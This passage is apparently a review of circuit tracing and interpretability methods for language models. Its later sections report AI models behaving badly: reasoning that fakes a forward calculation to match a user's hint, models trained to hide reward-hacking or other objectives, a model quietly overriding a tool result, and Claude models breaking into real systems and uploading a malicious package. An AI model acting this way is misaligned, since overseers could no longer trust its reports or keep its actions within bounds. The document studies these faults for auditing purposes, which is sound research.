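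### Errors, silent features and misleading labels

Error terms can make a graph useless on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which have no incoming edges, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a problem for debugging, because unusual inputs are often the ones that need explaining.

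Graphs also normally show only active features, even though a model's answer may depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so explaining a made-up answer may require knowing why those features were inactive. Checking every inactive feature would mean going through millions. Ameisen and colleagues instead compared pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin", and considered only features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works when the investigator already has an idea what to compare.

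Labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues first labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but later found that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Features can also be narrower than their labels. Haiku completed twelve test prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seem to represent "green" and are both active when a Claude model answers a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature matters for colour codes in programs, and inhibiting it changed the model's answer about the code for green. The difference was visible in the later features that each one usually influences. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 information about these later features,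 it became somewhat better at picking, from a group of similar features, the one that would change an answer. Its score improved from 0.446 to 0.355 over ten groups, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5.

### A test on a known mechanism

For most prompts, nobody knows the correct graph. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* therefore tests the method on a task that other researchers had already partly explained. GPT-2 Small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

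Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, which matched GPT-2's next token 59% of the time. The graph contained features that favour larger numbers, and finding them didn't require the specially designed experiments of the 2023 study. But many of them worked differently from the neurons. The most influential feature for the answer "18" mostly promoted numbers above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another affected the output only when the starting year ended in 11. Some seemed irrelevant or even harmful, such as one that promoted even numbers after odd ones and another that promoted small numbers.

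One reason may be that Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt, while the 2023 study combined many prompts. In a joint review from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, call attribution graphs "execution traces". The graphs can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but they don't directly show how it adds numbers in general.

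The transcoder itself may also distort the graph. The review cites evidence that language models arrange numbers along a spiral and add them by a kind of rotation. Attribution graphs of addition instead show separate features for particular combinations of digits. Transcoders are trained to reproduce outputs with few active features, which doesn't require them to preserve the spiral. A graph can therefore show correctly which inputs lead to which outputs but misrepresent how the model organises the computation.

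*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) questions whether transcoders are necessary. It repeats one of Anthropic's case studies with the model's own neurons and gets similar results. Using neurons avoids relying on an imperfect imitation of the model, but neurons are generally harder to label.

### Open tools

In May 2025, Anthropic released a free version of the method, described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Users can generate graphs for openly available models, label and group the features on the website Neuronpedia, and test their explanations by changing features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues report that the library works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. By the time of the joint review, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The Dallas example also worked on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Its graph again contained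 both the route through Texas and the shortcut.

Users still need a transcoder for their model, and training one takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide an open library for this training in *CLT-Forge*. They trained a transcoder for a Llama model with one billion parameters in 17 hours on eight H100s, and report replacement scores of about 0.8.

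Their graphs still freeze attention, but tools for studying it are starting to appear. Neuronpedia has added graphs from the OpenMOSS group that include attention, and *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for examining what individual attention heads do.

### Graphs for models that use images

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, which answers questions about images. They gave it a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet", then suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth. The later features and the output changed to match Earth. They did this in a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so the result is less direct evidence about the original model than the Sacramento swap is.

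They also looked at why the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. In their account, strong features for "hand" activate features for "five", which outweigh the visual evidence for six. This diagnosis is plausible but rests on inspecting the graph rather than on a measured repair. Making a graph took 20 minutes on one H100. Finding what its roughly 1,000 features respond to took another 20 hours of computing, and people then had to group the features by hand.

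Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, offer a better test of whether a graph helps to fix a fault. They studied FLUX.1, an image-generation model that often draws a red stop sign when the user asks for a white one. They traced a feature for red areas and found that features on the words "stop sign" activated it, while features for the requested colour inhibited it. For three such prompts, suppressing the red feature alone fixed only a minority of the images, but also suppressing three of the features that activated it fixed 26 to 30 out of 30.

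Suppressing four features might work better than suppressing one, no matter how the extra three are chosen. Mazur and colleagues therefore compared several ways of choosing the extra three, on eight prompts with 30 images each. A person who didn't know which method had produced each image judged the results.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
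| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus the three that stand out most against a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus the three most often active together with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph produced the right colour 5.4 percentage points more often than the next-best method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Its clearer advantage was destroying the object less often than that method did. It still destroyed the object in all 30 images of a blue strawberry, probably because a strawberry is hard to recognise without its red features.

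These graphs also have large gaps. After pruning, other features accounted for 46% of the input to features in the image part of the model, and error terms accounted for 30%. Each graph explains the activation of one feature at one step of the drawing process, so explaining a complete image would take a great many graphs.

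## Which faults in language models have internal traces uncovered?

Researchers have traced invented answers, misleading reasoning, gender bias and hidden objectives to features inside language models. In most of these cases, changing the features changed the model's behaviour roughly as researchers had predicted from the trace. It is much less clear how often they needed the trace, because questioning a model or editing its prompt can lead to the same diagnosis.

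### Why Claude guesses about some names

When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku answered that it couldn't confidently name one.

Lindsey and colleagues investigated this with attribution graphs, starting with the simpler question of which sport a person plays. They found that features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate Haiku's "can't answer" features by default, and features for unfamiliar names activate them further. For Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball". For the invented Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses them, so Haiku responds with an apology. In the Karpathy prompt, several "known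 answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The name was apparently familiar to Haiku, and this was enough to suppress the refusal even though Haiku lacked the answer.

The researchers then changed these features directly. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting them strongly in the Karpathy prompt eventually made it decline to answer. But activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make it refuse, and the changes generally had to be large compared with the features' normal activations. The circuit is therefore probably real but incomplete.

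Someone without access to the model's internals could ask Haiku for papers by researchers of varying fame and check the answers. That might show that Haiku guesses more often about familiar names, but not that it declines by default and that recognising a name switches this default off. That detail suggests a possible repair, which is to train the model to distinguish recognising a person from being able to recall the requested fact. One invented citation isn't enough to tell how many of Haiku's inventions arise this way.

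### Reasoning that doesn't match the computation

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' prompts, the user asked Haiku to multiply cos(23423) by 5 and mentioned getting 4 by hand. Haiku can't directly calculate this cosine. It gave the value as 0.8, which multiplied by 5 gives the user's answer. The true value is about 0.76 (in radians), so 0.8 doesn't look absurd.

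In the attribution graph, features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated features for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer, although its written steps looked like a forward calculation. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8. When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 instead, the graph showed that it did take the square root of 64.

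A simpler test, which anyone with access to the chat could have run, exposes the same fault. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning about the cosine always ended at the user's suggestion, while its reasoning about the square root always ended at the right answer. The graph shows the backward division as well, but it can't show why Haiku used the hint at all, because attribution graphs hold attention fixed. Lindsey and colleagues also point out that they had a clear guess about what they would find.

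*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to detect unfaithful chains of thought automatically. For each sentence in a chain, the program picks a few tokens where the model was uncertain and a different token would have changed what followed. It traces a small circuit from these tokens, and a neural network compresses the circuit into a vector. A second vector summarises the model's activations while it processes the sentence. The program links the circuit vectors into one graph of the whole chain and the activation vectors into another, then measures the distance between the two graphs. It learns from labelled examples to give unfaithful chains a larger distance than faithful ones.

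The table compares this detector with a language model that reads and judges each chain of thought. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the chains. The F1 score is high only if the detector catches most unfaithful chains and raises few false alarms.

| Dataset | Judge: accuracy | Circuits: accuracy | Judge: F1 | Circuits: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 52.9% | 69.0% | 59.4 | 60.8 |
| Factual questions | 61.1% | 78.0% | 67.3 | 71.5 |
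| Mathematics | 73.7% | 77.0% | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Biology | 70.2% | 78.0% | 69.2 | 79.7 |

The detector did better on every measure, though only slightly on some. The correct labels came from people who applied fixed criteria to the chains of thought. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't tell whether an explanation matches the computation by reading it. The scores therefore measure agreement with human annotators, who might miss an unfaithful explanation as fluent as Haiku's in the cosine example. The detector also transferred poorly between mathematics and the other subjects.

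### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a trace to repair a fault they had deliberately introduced. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the right label as accurately as profession did. On a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

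To find the cause, they built a circuit out of sparse autoencoder features instead of attention heads or neurons. They estimated each feature's effect on the classifier with integrated gradients and kept the 67 features with large effects. After looking at the texts that activated each feature and the words it made more likely, they judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promote words associated with women.

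The repair, called SHIFT, sets those 55 features to zero. Retraining the classifier on the same biased biographies then restores most of the accuracy it lost, without bringing the gender features back.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Match with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
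| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Of the four combinations of gender and profession, the worst group is the one on which the classifier performs worst. If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender 50% of the time.

Training on balanced biographies works just as well and needs no trace, so SHIFT is mainly useful when balanced data isn't available, as with the COVID-19 X-rays. Marks and colleagues also tried another method that needs no balanced data, which classifies biographies by their similarity to a list of named concepts. It was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.5% for SHIFT before retraining.

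The repair depended on features because the researchers couldn't interpret individual neurons well enough to decide which to remove. Even when they used the balanced data to pick 55 neurons, profession accuracy reached only 75.5%. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the repair with autoencoders specialised for the subject and gained another 1.7% in profession accuracy. But both studies used a classifier with one planted bias, and people can easily recognise features related to gender. Judging features by hand would be harder if the spurious cue were something like an author's writing style.

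### Tracing bad advice to a provocative feature

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied this in an OpenAI model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and also gave harmful answers on other subjects. They also studied a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

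In OpenAI's earlier approach, researchers compared the activations of sparse autoencoder features ("latents") in a model before and after fine-tuning. They then used steering to test the features that had changed most, adding or subtracting each feature's direction while the model wrote. But a large change doesn't show that a feature causes the bad behaviour. For example, training on health answers might make a "medicine" feature much more active even if that feature doesn't make the advice wrong. A feature that changed only slightly might matter more, but the researchers would never test it. The approach also needs two closely related models, one with the fault and one without.

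Latent attribution uses a single model and compares a bad and a good completion of the same prompt. For feature i at token t of the prompt, it estimates how much the feature contributed to a completion:

δ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here a is the model's activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. g is the gradient of the completion's loss with respect to the activation, and the loss is lower for more probable text. Like attribution patching, the formula gives a first-order estimate, here of how much the loss would rise if the feature returned to its average value. The program averages δ over the prompt's tokens to score each completion, subtracts the good completion's score from the bad one's, and averages the result over many pairs.

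Suppose feature A is 2 units above its average, and each unit lowers the loss by 0.3 for the bad completion and 0.1 for the good one. Its scores are 0.6 and 0.2, a difference of 0.4. Feature B is 5 units above its average, but each unit lowers both losses by 0.1, so both its scores are 0.5 and the difference is 0. Only feature A favours the bad completion, even though feature B is further above its average. Because the estimate relies on slopes, it can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off.

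Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of completions for the first model and 148 for the second. The highest-ranked features for harmful answers included ones close to the words "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". The same feature ranked first for both faults. It responded most strongly to emotionally charged political writing, and they named it the "provocative" feature.

The researchers then steered with the top 100 features from each method. More of the features picked by attribution than by the other method could reduce the bad behaviour in the faulty model or produce it in a healthy one. Steering a healthy model with the provocative feature increased harmful answers by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tested. These figures measure the effect of forcing the feature on, not how much of the original fault it caused. It would be hard to discover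 by reading the answers that one feature drives both faults. But the experiment compared two internal methods, so it doesn't show whether attribution would find the cause better than reading the answers or the training data would.

### Faults in Claude before its release

Traces have also helped with faults that nobody planted. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tool consists of two language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from it. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction.

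Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such cases, the descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it, and they suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker. One of the prompts mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

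This is a good example of a trace leading to the probable source of a real fault. A program that checked whether each prompt and its answer were in the same language would also have found these training examples, but only if someone had thought to run it. Retraining the model without them would be a stronger test of whether they caused the fault.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because features for "ends in 91" were already active on the question and outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The fault was visible in the transcript, so the researchers needed the trace only to explain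 it.

The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that aren't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens and check them with other methods.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and a different group of colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model in an "auditing game". *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Four teams are too few to show reliably which tools were responsible for success, and participants can't play again once they know the answer.

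Lindsey and colleagues later traced how the objective affected the model's answers. For example, when asked for a poem, the model often added a rhyme about having written the poem, because its training data described reward models as favoring such verses. The researchers found a feature for reward-model biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one when they presented the same text without the conversation format.

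Inhibiting this and related features reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. When the model listed law schools, inhibition also reduced the share of answers that ended by urging users to call the emergency services from 42% to 6%, and the share that ended by urging them to vote from 56% to 0%. The model's habit of adding chocolate to recipes, however, depended mostly on a direct association between recipes and chocolate, although inhibiting the bias features still changed one answer from "chocolate" to "vegetables". These results show how the objective worked, but the researchers already knew what it was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide better evidence about discovering faults. Automated investigators found the root cause of this model's behaviour more often with the group's tool than without it, even without access to the training data.

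### Internal tools against plain questioning

AuditBench repeats the game on a larger scale, with AI investigators in place of people. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained it not to reveal the behaviour. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

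Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by using another language model to write many fragments of text, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. Two other tools that generated prompts automatically reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of the three needed access to the target model's internals.

The five internal tools helped mainly with the easiest models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. The tools lowered the success rate by 3.8 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Steering models towards honesty was especially harmful because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

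Sparse autoencoders did help in one group of runs, where the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation. Two of the prompting tools did better, each succeeding in 15 of 16. In another case, the features pointed to programming contests, a good clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Some failures therefore come from how the investigator used the evidence, and a more capable investigator might do better.

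In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measure the value of internal tools separately from the value of asking a model to explain itself. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car, given ten facts about it. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and some had no training in explaining. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and one other kind of evidence, then predicted the model's decisions on new cases.

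| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No training in explaining | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it was truthful. Otherwise, the best evidence came from RelP, which combines gradients with the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient scores depended strongly on whether a fact was part of the rule, while scores from autoencoder features were almost unrelated to it. The features and transcoders were ready-made for the original Gemma, so they may not have captured what later training added. That would make this a harsh but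 realistic test of circuit tracing, since people often rely on ready-made tools.

Both benchmarks use planted faults. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary prompts. For instance, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Editing the prompt was enough to show that Gemma had been relying on the names instead of following the arithmetic. A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars.

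Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether internal tools help to predict the effect of such edits. An AI predictor read the original conversation and could consult sparse autoencoder features, natural-language descriptions of activations, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely how they were connected. The natural-language descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The study excluded activation patching and steering because a predictor that can intervene could nearly run the experiment itself. The negative result therefore applies only to methods that read activations, and the study leaves causal tracing untested.

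### Investigating real incidents

Anthropic used internal traces as supporting evidence when it investigated four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that its environment was a simulation. The investigators wanted to know whether this reasoning was sincere.

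One tool produced natural-language descriptions of the model's activations, and another measured how closely the activations resembled those that usually come before particular words. The results "weakly" suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence but still finds them hard to interpret.

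Most of the findings came from simpler methods. When the investigators showed Mythos 5 the responses from the real systems one at a time, it judged 79% of them to be real, compared with about 1% during the incident. They also edited the transcript and let the model continue. At one point in the transcript, stronger signs of a real system increased from about 11% to 88% the share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real, but its rate of actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

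Anthropic's investigators say they most trust the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience with these sources. But they relied on written reasoning in July when they announced that Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of the exercise, a claim they later acknowledged was too strong. I would give more weight to the edited transcripts, because they show what the model does when the evidence changes. Their main weakness is that a model may behave differently when continuing an edited transcript than it would in the original situation.

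## Why are explanations harder to produce and check in larger models?

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, few enough that Wang and colleagues could test each one when they looked for a circuit in the model. Widely used models are hundreds or thousands of times larger. Their decisions are harder to explain for several reasons, some of which have more to do with long texts or the tools than with model size.

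### The first attempt at 70 billion parameters

Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an early test of circuit methods on a large model in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions, but looked only at the last step, in which the model has already identified the correct answer text and has to produce the matching letter.

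The standard tools worked at this size. The team split the logit into direct contributions, inspected attention and patched activations, and found a small set of attention heads and MLPs that produce the letter. Some were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right option and copy it.

The researchers had more trouble finding out how these heads recognise the right label. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position. On ordinary questions, the researchers could compress the queries and keys into far fewer dimensions without hurting performance, and what remained partly encoded an option's place in the list, such as "second item". But this explained only part of the heads' behaviour when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, even though changing the letters doesn't change an option's place in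 the list.

The Chinchilla study also left open how the model determined which answer was right. Two years later, Kamath and colleagues found "correct answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not what activated them. In both studies, it was easier to locate the important parts than to explain what they respond to.

### More nodes and many more pairs

The number of nodes in an attribution graph depends on how many features are active on each token and on how many tokens there are. Ameisen and colleagues reported an average of 88 active features per token for their largest transcoder on the 18-layer research model and 235 for the largest one on Haiku. Since n nodes form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the possible connections grow much faster than the nodes:

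| Model | Features per token | Tokens | Feature nodes | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 88 | 100 | 8,800 | 39 million |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 235 | 100 | 23,500 | 276 million |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 235 | 1,000 | 235,000 | 28 billion |

These are upper limits, because a feature can't influence features in earlier layers or at earlier words. Going from the research model to Haiku multiplies the pairs by about 7, while making the prompt ten times longer multiplies them by 100, so prompt length matters more here than the choice of model. The number of active features also depends on how researchers train the transcoder, not just on the model.

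One backward pass gives all the edges into a node, so computing the edges is less of a problem than it looks from the table. Reading them is harder, because pruning a graph to make it smaller also leaves out more of the computation. For one acronym prompt, the completeness score fell from 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

An explanation that should hold across prompts involves far more possible connections. Haiku's 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs. Ameisen and colleagues can compute a fixed weight for any pair, but these weights contain a lot of interference. All the features write to and read from the same residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active on the same text. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many had no clear relation to games.

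Giving more weight to pairs of features that are often active together made the list of connections easier to understand, but it also hides inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so their connection disappears from the list even though it matters a great deal.

### Approximation error

A transcoder reproduces a model's MLP layers only approximately. Ameisen and colleagues measured a reconstruction error of 11.5% for a transcoder with 10 million features on an 18-layer model. The error was 21.7% for Haiku, even though its transcoder had 30 million features.

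Two models aren't enough to show that error grows with model size, especially since Haiku and the research model differ in other ways too. Nobody knows what error a much larger transcoder for Haiku would have. Within each model, the error fell as the researchers added features. But more features take more computation, and the computation needed to train a transcoder also rises steeply with the size of the model.

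A transcoder that copies a model's activations more accurately may still explain the model less faithfully. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in a model and in its transcoder-based copy, then compared the effects. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error, but they matched the direction of the effects slightly less well and the size clearly less well.

A given amount of error may also do more harm in a better model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that inserting a single sparse autoencoder usually made a language model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires inserting several at once. Many papers obscured how severe the damage was by reporting it as a raw increase in loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than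 one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing loss takes more computation the lower it already is.

Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.1), where C is the computing power used. If inserting an autoencoder raises this part from 3.0 to 3.2, it cancels out a 1.9-fold increase in computing power (3.2/3.0 to the tenth power). The same rise from 1.0 to 1.2 cancels out a 6.2-fold increase. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed with the general point in reply to Bushnaq, but noted that it is difficult to find the right curve for a real model.

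### When other parts take over

Ablation is supposed to show whether a part matters, but other parts can make up for the missing one. Suppose an attention head adds 2 points to the logit for the right answer. When an investigator switches it off, a later head increases its own contribution from 0.5 to 2.1. The logit falls by only

2 − (2.1 − 0.5) = 0.4

so the first head looks unimportant, although it supplied 2 points in the normal run.

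In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They named this the hydra effect. It appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups.

Models can store facts redundantly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an investigator can still interpret them. But an investigator who tests them one at a time may conclude that none matters.

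Even GPT-2 small has backup name movers, but backups are harder to find in a larger model. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, few enough to test one by one. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 heads, which form about 13 million pairs, and a function with two backups would require testing triples. Searches that score whole sets of parts, like JuntaLearner's, are one way to avoid trying every combination.

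### Answers that follow thousands of tokens

Many models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning, and call tools such as search engines, before they answer. An attribution graph explains one token. If a model writes 5,000 tokens before a bad decision and each graph takes a minute to compute, tracing every token takes 83 hours and produces too many graphs for anyone to read.

An investigator can limit tracing to the tokens that seem decisive, as Shen and colleagues did by picking a few uncertain tokens in each sentence. But the final answer may depend on a sentence in the middle of the reasoning, which depends on an earlier one. If the cause of a decision passes through ten such steps, and the graph for each step accounts for 80% of the influence on that step, the linked graphs account for only about 11% of the influence from start to finish (0.8¹⁰).

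Tool calls interrupt the trace, because the text a search engine or other program returns comes from outside the network. To explain why the model read a misleading web page, the investigator has to trace the tokens of the search query separately.

Long texts also make attention more important, and standard attribution graphs hold attention fixed. If a model is given fifty pages of search results, such a graph can't show why it relied on one particular passage.

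Checking an explanation also takes longer. For a single token, the investigator can change a feature and read off the new logits. If the change comes early in a long answer, the model may write completely different text afterwards, and random sampling makes the text vary even without a change, so the investigator needs many continuations with and without the change. If a behavior appears in about half of 100 continuations, the standard error of that rate is 5 percentage points, so small effects are easy to miss.

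### Labelling features

People have usually had to interpret the graph that the computer produces. Anthropic's researchers estimated in March 2025 that it took a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels, but found the labels they wrote themselves more reliable.

Larger transcoders add to this work because their features are more specific, an effect called feature splitting. For example, the features that make Haiku say "during" were narrower in larger transcoders. A smaller transcoder would give broader features but capture less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand, which takes time and probably loses information. Grouping also makes prompts harder to compare, since different features in a group may be active on each prompt.

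Splitting can also make a label wrong. In a related problem called feature absorption, specific features take over some of the cases that a general one should cover. The general feature might then activate for every US city except New York and Los Angeles. A person who looked at the examples that activate it most strongly would probably label it "US cities". If a prompt mentioned New York, the feature would not activate, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the model hadn't treated New York as a US city.

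Language models can do more of the labelling, but a description of when part of a network is active may not reveal what it does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the output for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John.

### Circuits in Qwen models of different sizes

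Size doesn't always make a mechanism harder to find. Open tools compute an attribution graph in a few seconds to a minute or two on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used such graphs to compare five models in this range in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which they describe as the largest study of feature circuits in open models.

One test uses sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model has to anticipate the word "accountant". The two smallest models always produced "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the models in between improved steadily with size.

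The researchers labelled only some of the graphs by hand, and in these they found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", which activated features for saying "an". A program then searched the other examples for features that were active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had it in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most strongly. The program found much the same features as the manual search.

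Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five where a model had failed greatly improved its choices, while doing the same to random features didn't help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze all other features. This supports the route in the graph, in which "accountant" works partly through later features for the article rather than by directly raising the logit for "an".

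The planning mechanism was clearest in the largest model. The smallest models seldom had any planning features active. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer when they failed than when they succeeded, and the 14-billion-parameter model had many whether it failed or succeeded. A bigger model may therefore be easier to explain on a task that smaller ones can't do.

But this is a simple choice between two words, in models much smaller than the leading ones. The planning features also had only a small share of the influence on the answer. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest helps the model recognise that it needs an article at all, which their explanation doesn't cover. When writing rhyming couplets, even the larger of these models seldom planned far ahead, although Lindsey and colleagues had found such planning in the Haiku model.

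### Are neurons readable after all?

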